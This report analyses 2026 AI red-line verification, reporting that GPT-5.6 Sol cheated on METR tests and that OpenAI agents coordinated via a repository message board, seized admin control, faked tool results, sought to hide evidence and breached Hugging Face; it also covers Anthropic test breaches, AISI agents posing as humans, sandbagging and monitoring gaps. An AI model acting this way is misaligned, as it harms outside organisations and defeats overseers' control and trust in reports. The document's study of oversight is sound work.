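The reason was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same standard software. The horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

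| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Above |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the estimated horizon too short. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could change the result without changing the model.

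METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is probably right, but its reliance on OpenAI's data means it isn't fully independent verification. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. According to METR, the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

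### Why one long task can decide the result

METR's suite has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR said in May 2026 that its current suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. A higher figure is an extrapolation from a curve that relates success to task length. In its simplest form the curve is

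$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b\log_2 t$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the results. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks, and the suite has ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer. The model solves six of the ten, fails three and cheats on one. If the evaluator counts the cheating as a failure, the score is six out of ten, and a curve through the success rates at 4 and 16 hours gives a horizon of 28 hours. If the evaluator discards that attempt, the score is six out of nine and the horizon is 64 hours. If the evaluator counts it as a success, the score is seven out of ten and the horizon is 141 hours. The model has therefore crossed a 40-hour red line unless the evaluator counts the cheating as a failure.

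More 16-hour tasks would reduce the problem, but a reliable test needs tasks longer than the threshold itself. The critique of OpenAI's line proposes that developers halt when METR's horizon, as evaluated by an independent body, passes two months, or about 350 working hours. This would give regulators a definite number, but nobody can yet measure a horizon that long. If an evaluator wrote twenty tasks of that length and had three people complete each one to measure how long humans take, the timing alone would take ten person-years.

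### When a model recognises the test

Cheating tends to make a model look more capable, but a model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging among its "research categories", which are abilities that OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. Under the framework, if a model sandbags, OpenAI would use testing methods that overcome it or make a cautious upper estimate of what the model would otherwise have scored.

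A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often these occurred. Such reasoning does not show that Sol sandbagged.

The possibility weakens negative findings in particular. Let *q* be the share of attempts in which a model recognises the test and deliberately fails, and *p* its success rate when it tries. The tester then observes a success rate of

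$$p_{\text{observed}}=(1-q)\,p$$

In the earlier cyber calculation, 299 failures in a row ruled out a success rate of 1 per cent or more. If *q* were 90 per cent, the same failures would rule out only rates of 10 per cent or more. If the model recognised every test and always failed on purpose, no number of failures would rule out any success rate.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. But the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the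 company's internal systems.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of how much research their models do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

A share of the work can't be read directly as a speed-up. Suppose a fixed amount of research has to be done step by step and AI completes a share *f* of it instantly. The speed-up is then

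$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

With *f* at 26 per cent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, *f* would have to reach 50 per cent, and a fivefold speed-up would take 80 per cent. The true effect could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, if Claude runs useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have done. We therefore can't tell from the 26 per cent figure whether Anthropic has crossed its own line.

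OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, highlighted a chart in the announcement that shows how the median OpenAI researcher's daily work with coding agents has changed. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The intern isn't one of the framework's thresholds, and the announcement doesn't establish whether OpenAI has reached the High threshold, which refers to a mid-career engineer.

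Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay for the company that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He based this on "internal results", which outsiders can't examine.

In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published one internal series and proposed it as a common measure for all developers. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average

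$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and that Pachocki proposed no specific first limit.

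Different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, partly because their models split text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 200 on a passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they score 0.8 and 1.0 per token. Companies also use different evaluation texts. OpenAI's numbers come from its own internal code, and third parties can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

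Perplexity also doesn't capture some of the progress that OpenAI's threshold covers. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's own example of a generational improvement, falls within that period, so it would barely change the score.

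Despite these weaknesses, a change in the trend within one company would still be informative, and Mowshowitz thinks the published scores strengthen the case that progress is accelerating. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains similar scores, so some outsiders may have seen more than the public has. But nobody outside the companies seems to publish a regular series on how much AI speeds up the companies' research.

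### What researchers think of such a line

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked people in the field whether a red line on automated AI research was a good idea. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits. The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through recommendations or professional contacts, so the study is better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view.

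Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on red lines. One researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another questioned where self-improvement begins, since even ordinary tools that speed up code contribute to it. A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

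The main difficulty was that the more concrete a red line is, the less well it indicates danger. For example, several participants mentioned the 40-hour horizon as a milestone, but it mostly measures how well a model carries out a task that someone else has chosen. Fifteen participants distinguished this from coming up with research ideas, which many of them expected to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned limited computing power as a possible constraint. A model could therefore pass the 40-hour mark and speed up research only a little. A threshold for the speed-up itself would be a better indicator of danger, but only the company has the data to measure it.

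Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Their suggestions included mandatory reports on research automation and more visibility into models that companies use internally. One wanted evaluators to measure directly how much AI speeds up researchers at the leading companies. Such measurements would be more useful than another public benchmark, especially since half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of research to themselves.

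### The records an institute would need

To check OpenAI's late sign, an institute would need the start and finish dates of every major training run, including those for unreleased models. It would also need a saved copy of each model to run the same tests on all of them and judge whether two steps were equally large. For Anthropic's twofold test, it would need records of computing power, staff numbers and experiments comparing old and new algorithms. Without these records, it couldn't separate AI's contribution from the effect of a bigger budget.

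Logs from internal research agents would show which tasks the agents completed and how often people had to step in. An institute could rate a random sample of the logs itself instead of relying on ratings by the developer's model. It could also ask the developer to randomly assign similar research tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare the time taken. Such a trial would measure the gain on individual tasks, but the company as a whole might speed up less if researchers had to wait for computing power.

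An institute could measure perplexity without trusting a company's calculation. It would keep a secret collection of new text, obtain the probabilities that each model assigns to it, and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, so that models with different tokenisers could be compared. But the institute would need access to models as they were at the end of their initial training, and companies often don't release those versions.

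OpenAI has asked for some of this itself. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements in September, and its *People must remain in control of the future* said in November that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Pachocki wants regulators to make developers publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Published figures would help, but an institute would still have to check that they were complete, because a company could leave out its fastest project. The institute would also need to start collecting records well before a company approached the line, because both companies' tests compare the present pace with an earlier one. If it started late, it would have to accept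 the company's own account of the earlier pace.

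## Agents that left their tests in summer 2026 and the investigations that followed

A limit on behaviour should be easier to check than a limit on the pace of research, since a single log of a break-in can prove that a developer crossed it. In the summer of 2026, agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) got out of their tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI and acted against real organisations. All three later published accounts. Each had run the tests itself and held most of the evidence, so it is unclear how much an outsider could have established without them.

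### How OpenAI learned of its own breach

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off its safety filters for the test. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal repository. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began leaving one another messages in this repository in May, during training, and by the end of the month some had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble four times.

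| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Cyber tests were still running in June |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the repository | OpenAI took the repository offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
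| 19 July | Monitoring software raised an alert about another ExploitGym run | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 July, between the third alert and the fourth. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but still could not name the model behind them.

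OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the breach had exposed its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

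Hugging Face could see the attack but not identify the attacker. OpenAI had transcripts in which its agents discussed the attack at length, but its staff had not made the connection. The attacker was identified by matching the two companies' records, so an inspector with only one company's records might have done no better.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. It also claims that its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when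 it made the claim.

### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

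METR worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had all of this material as well as its infrastructure logs and training records, and it reviewed millions of past runs for similar behaviour. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings.

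METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's account is consistent with a large group of agents sharing tools and stolen credentials. METR and OpenAI agree that an unreleased research model did most of the work and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. METR puts the research model's share of the agents at about 95 per cent. Both attribute the behaviour partly to tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

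METR's figures are much better than they would have been if it had stopped as first planned. OpenAI initially offered two days on its premises and a small selection of transcripts, which grew to about 285 during that visit. On a second visit, METR picked messages at random from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and found that most were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

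METR then drew a fresh sample of 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a particular agent. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at 94.6 per cent, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, but the improvement on 30 per cent is clear. METR discovered the gap by comparing the transcripts with the message board. If OpenAI had supplied only the transcripts, METR would have had no easy way to tell how many were missing.

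METR also could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the alerts. METR therefore did not check most of the sequence in the table above, including the decisions not to stop.

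There was also too much material for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if Sol's analysis had been misleading. An institute would do better to use another developer's model, although giving one company's confidential transcripts to a competitor's model would create other problems.

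OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report before publication. For example, METR's private report had more than a hundred passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty in the public version. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its findings, and its candour is a good sign, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not need to consider this.

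### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers to the benchmark's tasks. METR thinks that most of the agents wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR's classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. By these classifications, which METR had little time to check, most of the sampled agents had both interests, so the disagreement is about which motive came first.

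The accounts of whether the agents falsified records are harder to reconcile. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set, in which an agent had made a tool return a false result. All were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Those graders and monitors may use a different log from the one METR received, or OpenAI may consider a log intact if it accurately records a false result. An investigator would need to know which, because a transcript is weak evidence of what an agent did if the agent can alter what goes into it.

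METR's transcripts make it hard to believe Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and others noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on. In one case an agent refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

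The agents' motives make little difference to whether they crossed a red line on behaviour. The World Economic Forum's rule against unauthorised break-ins concerns what a system does, and records from both the attacker's and the victim's side show that OpenAI's agents broke in. Motives may matter more for deciding how OpenAI should respond. The incident also provides evidence about capability, although it was not planned as a test. OpenAI describes it as a successful attack on hardened production environments, which is much stronger evidence than AISI could get from its undefended simulated network.

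### Finding three breaches in 141,000 runs

The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cyber tests and found three instances in which its models got from a third party's test environment onto the internet and into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic announced the results at the end of July, blamed misconfigured environments and paused the evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

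An outsider reading runs at random would have had little hope of finding these breaches. Suppose each took place in a single run. A sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the three. If the inspector reads a share *f* of all the runs, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^3$$

which reaches 95 per cent only when *f* is about 0.63, or roughly 89,000 runs. Finding all three would take even more reading.

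An inspector could save a lot of work by starting with network records, listing every run that connected to an address outside the test, and reading only those transcripts. The companies that operated the environments may have held some of these records, so an institute might have obtained them without relying on Anthropic. But it would first have had to know that the tests existed and which companies hosted them.

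Victims can also report intrusions they notice, but Hugging Face had unusually good records and still could not tell whose agents it had caught. A smaller organisation might notice nothing. So it is quite possible that nobody outside Anthropic would have identified its models if the company had not searched and published what it found. Its review also required logs going back more than three months, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have done it.

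A meaningful rate of misconduct would count only the runs in which the model had a way out of the test, because a model in a properly sealed test cannot reach a real organisation, however it is inclined to behave. Dividing three by 141,000 therefore does not give a meaningful rate.

### AISI's own incident

AISI found the same kind of behaviour in its own tests, which it ran with internet access. In early August it reported that agents had taken 19 actions on the real internet that no one had asked for, in 10 of 122 runs. According to The Indian Express, the agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and posed as a human to get a person's approval for running malicious code on a live website.

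Ten runs out of 122 is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 15 per cent. This figure is far more useful than Anthropic's three in 141,000 because AISI's agents had access to the outside world, but it applies only to AISI's tasks and instructions.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, said that the actions failed and that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI described some of the activity as sustained, which suggests that it did not detect the activity immediately. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but an institute that investigates its own incident has the same conflict of interest as a developer. Its account would be more convincing if another body had access to its logs.

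In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October, AISI set out its changes and the work still to do. It removed internet access from the tests, redesigned them and introduced live monitoring. Later that month it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack.

### The cost of sealing a test

A real attacker can use the internet to look up newly published flaws, download tools and find passwords that people have accidentally made public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face relied heavily on such passwords. A test without the internet may therefore underestimate what a model could do for a criminal. The new scores will also be hard to compare with those from AISI's earlier tests on simulated networks, because a lower success rate could come from a weaker model or from the stricter environment.

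Testers can recover some of the realism by giving the model a stored copy of useful web pages and software. The copy has to be on an isolated machine, because a service that fetches material on request is itself a connection to the outside. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access and provided the software repository as a safer substitute, but the blogger Dubach writes that this allowed dependency became a path to the internet.

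Sealing a test also hides misconduct. The agent in AISI's test could reach real people, which is how AISI discovered that it would invent human identities. In a sealed test, the agent would have had nobody to deceive, and AISI might have concluded that it stayed within its instructions. To learn how a model behaves, a tester has to give it something to attack and make sure that the target is fake.

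### GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation

AISI used this approach to test a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. It built a complete simulation that included targets outside the assigned task, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported the results at the end of September. Without being asked to, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

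The difference is probably real. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1 per cent of the time. However, that does not establish that Astra is more inclined to break the rules. The figures count completed attacks, so they depend on how often a model tries and on how often it succeeds:

$$P(\text{completed attack})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

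If both models tried in 40 per cent of runs, Astra would need to succeed in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent to produce these results. The two would then behave equally badly, and Astra would only be better at hacking. A rule about conduct should therefore count failed attempts as well as successful ones. A rule that counted only successes would have missed AISI's live incident, in which every action failed.

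A model that recognises that it is in a simulation might behave well because it is being tested, or attack more freely because nobody can get hurt. The Hugging Face transcripts are some evidence against dismissing Astra's behaviour as harmless play, since other OpenAI models noted that real systems were off limits and attacked them anyway.

The rates also don't predict how often the public version would misbehave. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. If Astra's rate fell by the same factor, it would be about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 such tasks would still have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one attack. Companies run agents on this scale, and the ExploitGym experiments in July involved tens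 of thousands of them.

The simulation can prove that a model sometimes breaks a rule under stated conditions, without harming a real target. That would establish a crossing if the red line prohibited a model from attacking unassigned targets in a standard test. If the red line prohibits real break-ins, a simulated break-in is a warning that the model may cross it.

### The American guidance of 16 October

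In October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The practices, summarised by The Vanguard USA, concern what the agencies call control incidents. In these incidents, agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told them to take, and those actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

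Agents can meet this definition without harming anyone outside the company. The agents that took over OpenAI's repository in June would have met it two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's production systems. An attack that agents organised among themselves also seems to qualify, because other agents are not the operator.

The practices cover each stage of an incident, from preparation to reporting. Before a test, operators should give agents only the access they need, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway and try to break their own controls. They should bring in independent auditors, and senior leaders should judge the risk acceptable before a test starts or resumes. During the test, operators should watch for agents that cross set boundaries. They can, for instance, plant decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. They should also have rules for shutting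 agents down, including when the monitoring fails.

After an incident, operators should preserve the model's weights and the test environment for investigators. Before restarting any agents, they should check that logging, monitoring and shutdown systems work. They should report to CISA as existing law requires, share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible.

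These rules are sensible, and several closely match what went wrong in July. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the repository. But formal approval by senior leaders would have helped only if they had understood the message board, and at that point they did not. A company can also ignore the guidance without penalty.

### What an investigator would need

The summer's cases suggest what records a company or institute should keep for an outside investigator. The most basic is a complete list of runs, so that the investigator can choose a sample instead of accepting one. Each action also needs an accurate timestamp. METR had only rough start and end times for its transcripts and had to reconstruct the rest from clues inside them. Network traffic and tool use should be logged on a separate machine that the agents cannot reach, because by 19 July agents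 had administrator access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigator can then compare this log with the transcripts, as METR compared the transcripts with the message board.

The company should also keep a usable copy of the model. With access to the research model, METR could have rerun the tasks under different conditions to see what triggered the attack. In July, METR had called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas METR had six days on site for a narrower set of questions. If evaluators already worked inside the company, as some developers have proposed, they could at least begin investigating before the company selected the evidence.

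Companies should have to report a loss of control within a fixed time of discovering it, even if they know of no victim. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to OpenAI's discovery on 5 July, it would have expired on 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. An institute might not have acted on the report in those three days, but it could have connected the two cases as soon as Hugging Face announced its breach. Victims should therefore report to the same body, including technical details that they cannot safely publish.

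An institute that runs its own dangerous tests needs an isolated facility. The machines should have no connection to the internet or to the institute's other systems, and each agent should get its own environment, which staff delete after preserving the logs. Someone who can stop a run at once must be on duty. The institute also needs a secure place to store unreleased models and read confidential transcripts, with enough computing power to analyse thousands of them.

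It is less clear that British law requires anyone to tell AISI about such an incident. On 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

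## The UK institute: staff, money and access to models

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that British law gives AISI no power to make a developer share a model. Changing this would take legislation. The institute has money, skilled staff and powerful computers, but it relies on companies, most of them American, to voluntarily share the models it tests before release. In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked two of those companies to hold back their newest models.

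### From one researcher to over a hundred

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the pace of development surprised even them. When the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

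AISI says on its website that it receives £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with universities. These figures date from before July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so the budget may have changed. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warns that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of leading AI models.

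The move puts AISI's staff close to the prime minister, which may help them be heard. But although AISI is independent of the companies, it isn't independent of ministers. A finding against an American developer could be awkward for Burnham, who has to deal with Washington and used a trip to the United Nations in September to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety.

AISI pays less than the private sector, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has still recruited top technical talent. Some of its leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their knowledge of how developers build and test models is valuable. But staff who could earn far more at a developer may one day want a job there, which creates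 a conflict of interest. A waiting period before they could take one would reduce the conflict but make recruitment harder.

### What the money can buy

The companies have far more money than AISI. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords that the leading global companies are spending about £500 billion on AI this year. A developer with 1 per cent of that total would be spending £5 billion, about 76 times AISI's budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million to the government's AI Biosecurity Lab, three times what AISI spends in a year.

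Testing a model costs far less than building one, which makes this gap less important. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85. At a conservative exchange rate of one dollar to the pound, 1 per cent of AISI's budget would pay for more than 7,000 such runs. The institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), but it can afford to spend more.

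AISI could probably afford a large laboratory trial too. To show that a model gives novices little help with biology, a trial like the one in 2025 would need about 365 people in each of two groups. If each person attended 39 four-hour sessions at an assumed £15 an hour, pay would total about £1.7 million, before the costs of staff, materials and laboratories. Time is the harder problem, because each participant needs eight weeks, so the trial would take at least that long even with several laboratories.

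AISI's tests are strongest where it needs only a model and computers. It already runs the cyber tests itself, and its simulation for GPT-6 Astra also tested behaviour. It has tested safeguards since at least April 2024, when it found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the public models it tried. In biology, it still needs trials of what people do with a model's answers. AISI also studies how well models can do AI research on their own, but without a company's records it can't tell how much they speed that company up.

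### The loss and return of early access

Until the summer of 2026, AISI seemed to have little trouble getting access to models. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that AISI had been among the few bodies to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But that month the US temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

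On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies partly on the Financial Times. Anthropic's announcement said only a set of US organisations had access. The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

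AISI could still use Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards. It could check what this public version refused to do, but it couldn't measure the abilities behind those refusals. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, was below its higher weapons threshold partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. An institute that has never tested Mythos 5.1 can't properly check that comparison.

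MPs had trouble getting answers from AISI during this period. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on behalf of the House of Commons committee he chairs. The committee had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier, and AISI had eventually offered a date when members would be away. In a letter to Byrne that month, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not had Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to it. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". Prioritising those models is reasonable, but AISI can't be sure that a model is a minor update until it has tested it.

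On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with American partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

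The report is probably accurate, because officials of both governments supported it and the US official defended the policy. It is less clear that the request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks earlier. The US official said the policy had applied to "every new frontier model", yet AISI had tested Astra before its release. Both can be true if US testers had finished with Astra before AISI tested it.

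A request to wait for a review is milder than a ban, but if the review lasts beyond the launch date, AISI loses its chance to test the model before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched two days before Politico's report. AISI could have used the public versions from launch, like any other customer.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month The Indian Express quoted Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirming that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named.

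| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | Anthropic's announcement and AISI's director |
| By early September | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before its release | AISI's director and the Cabinet Office |
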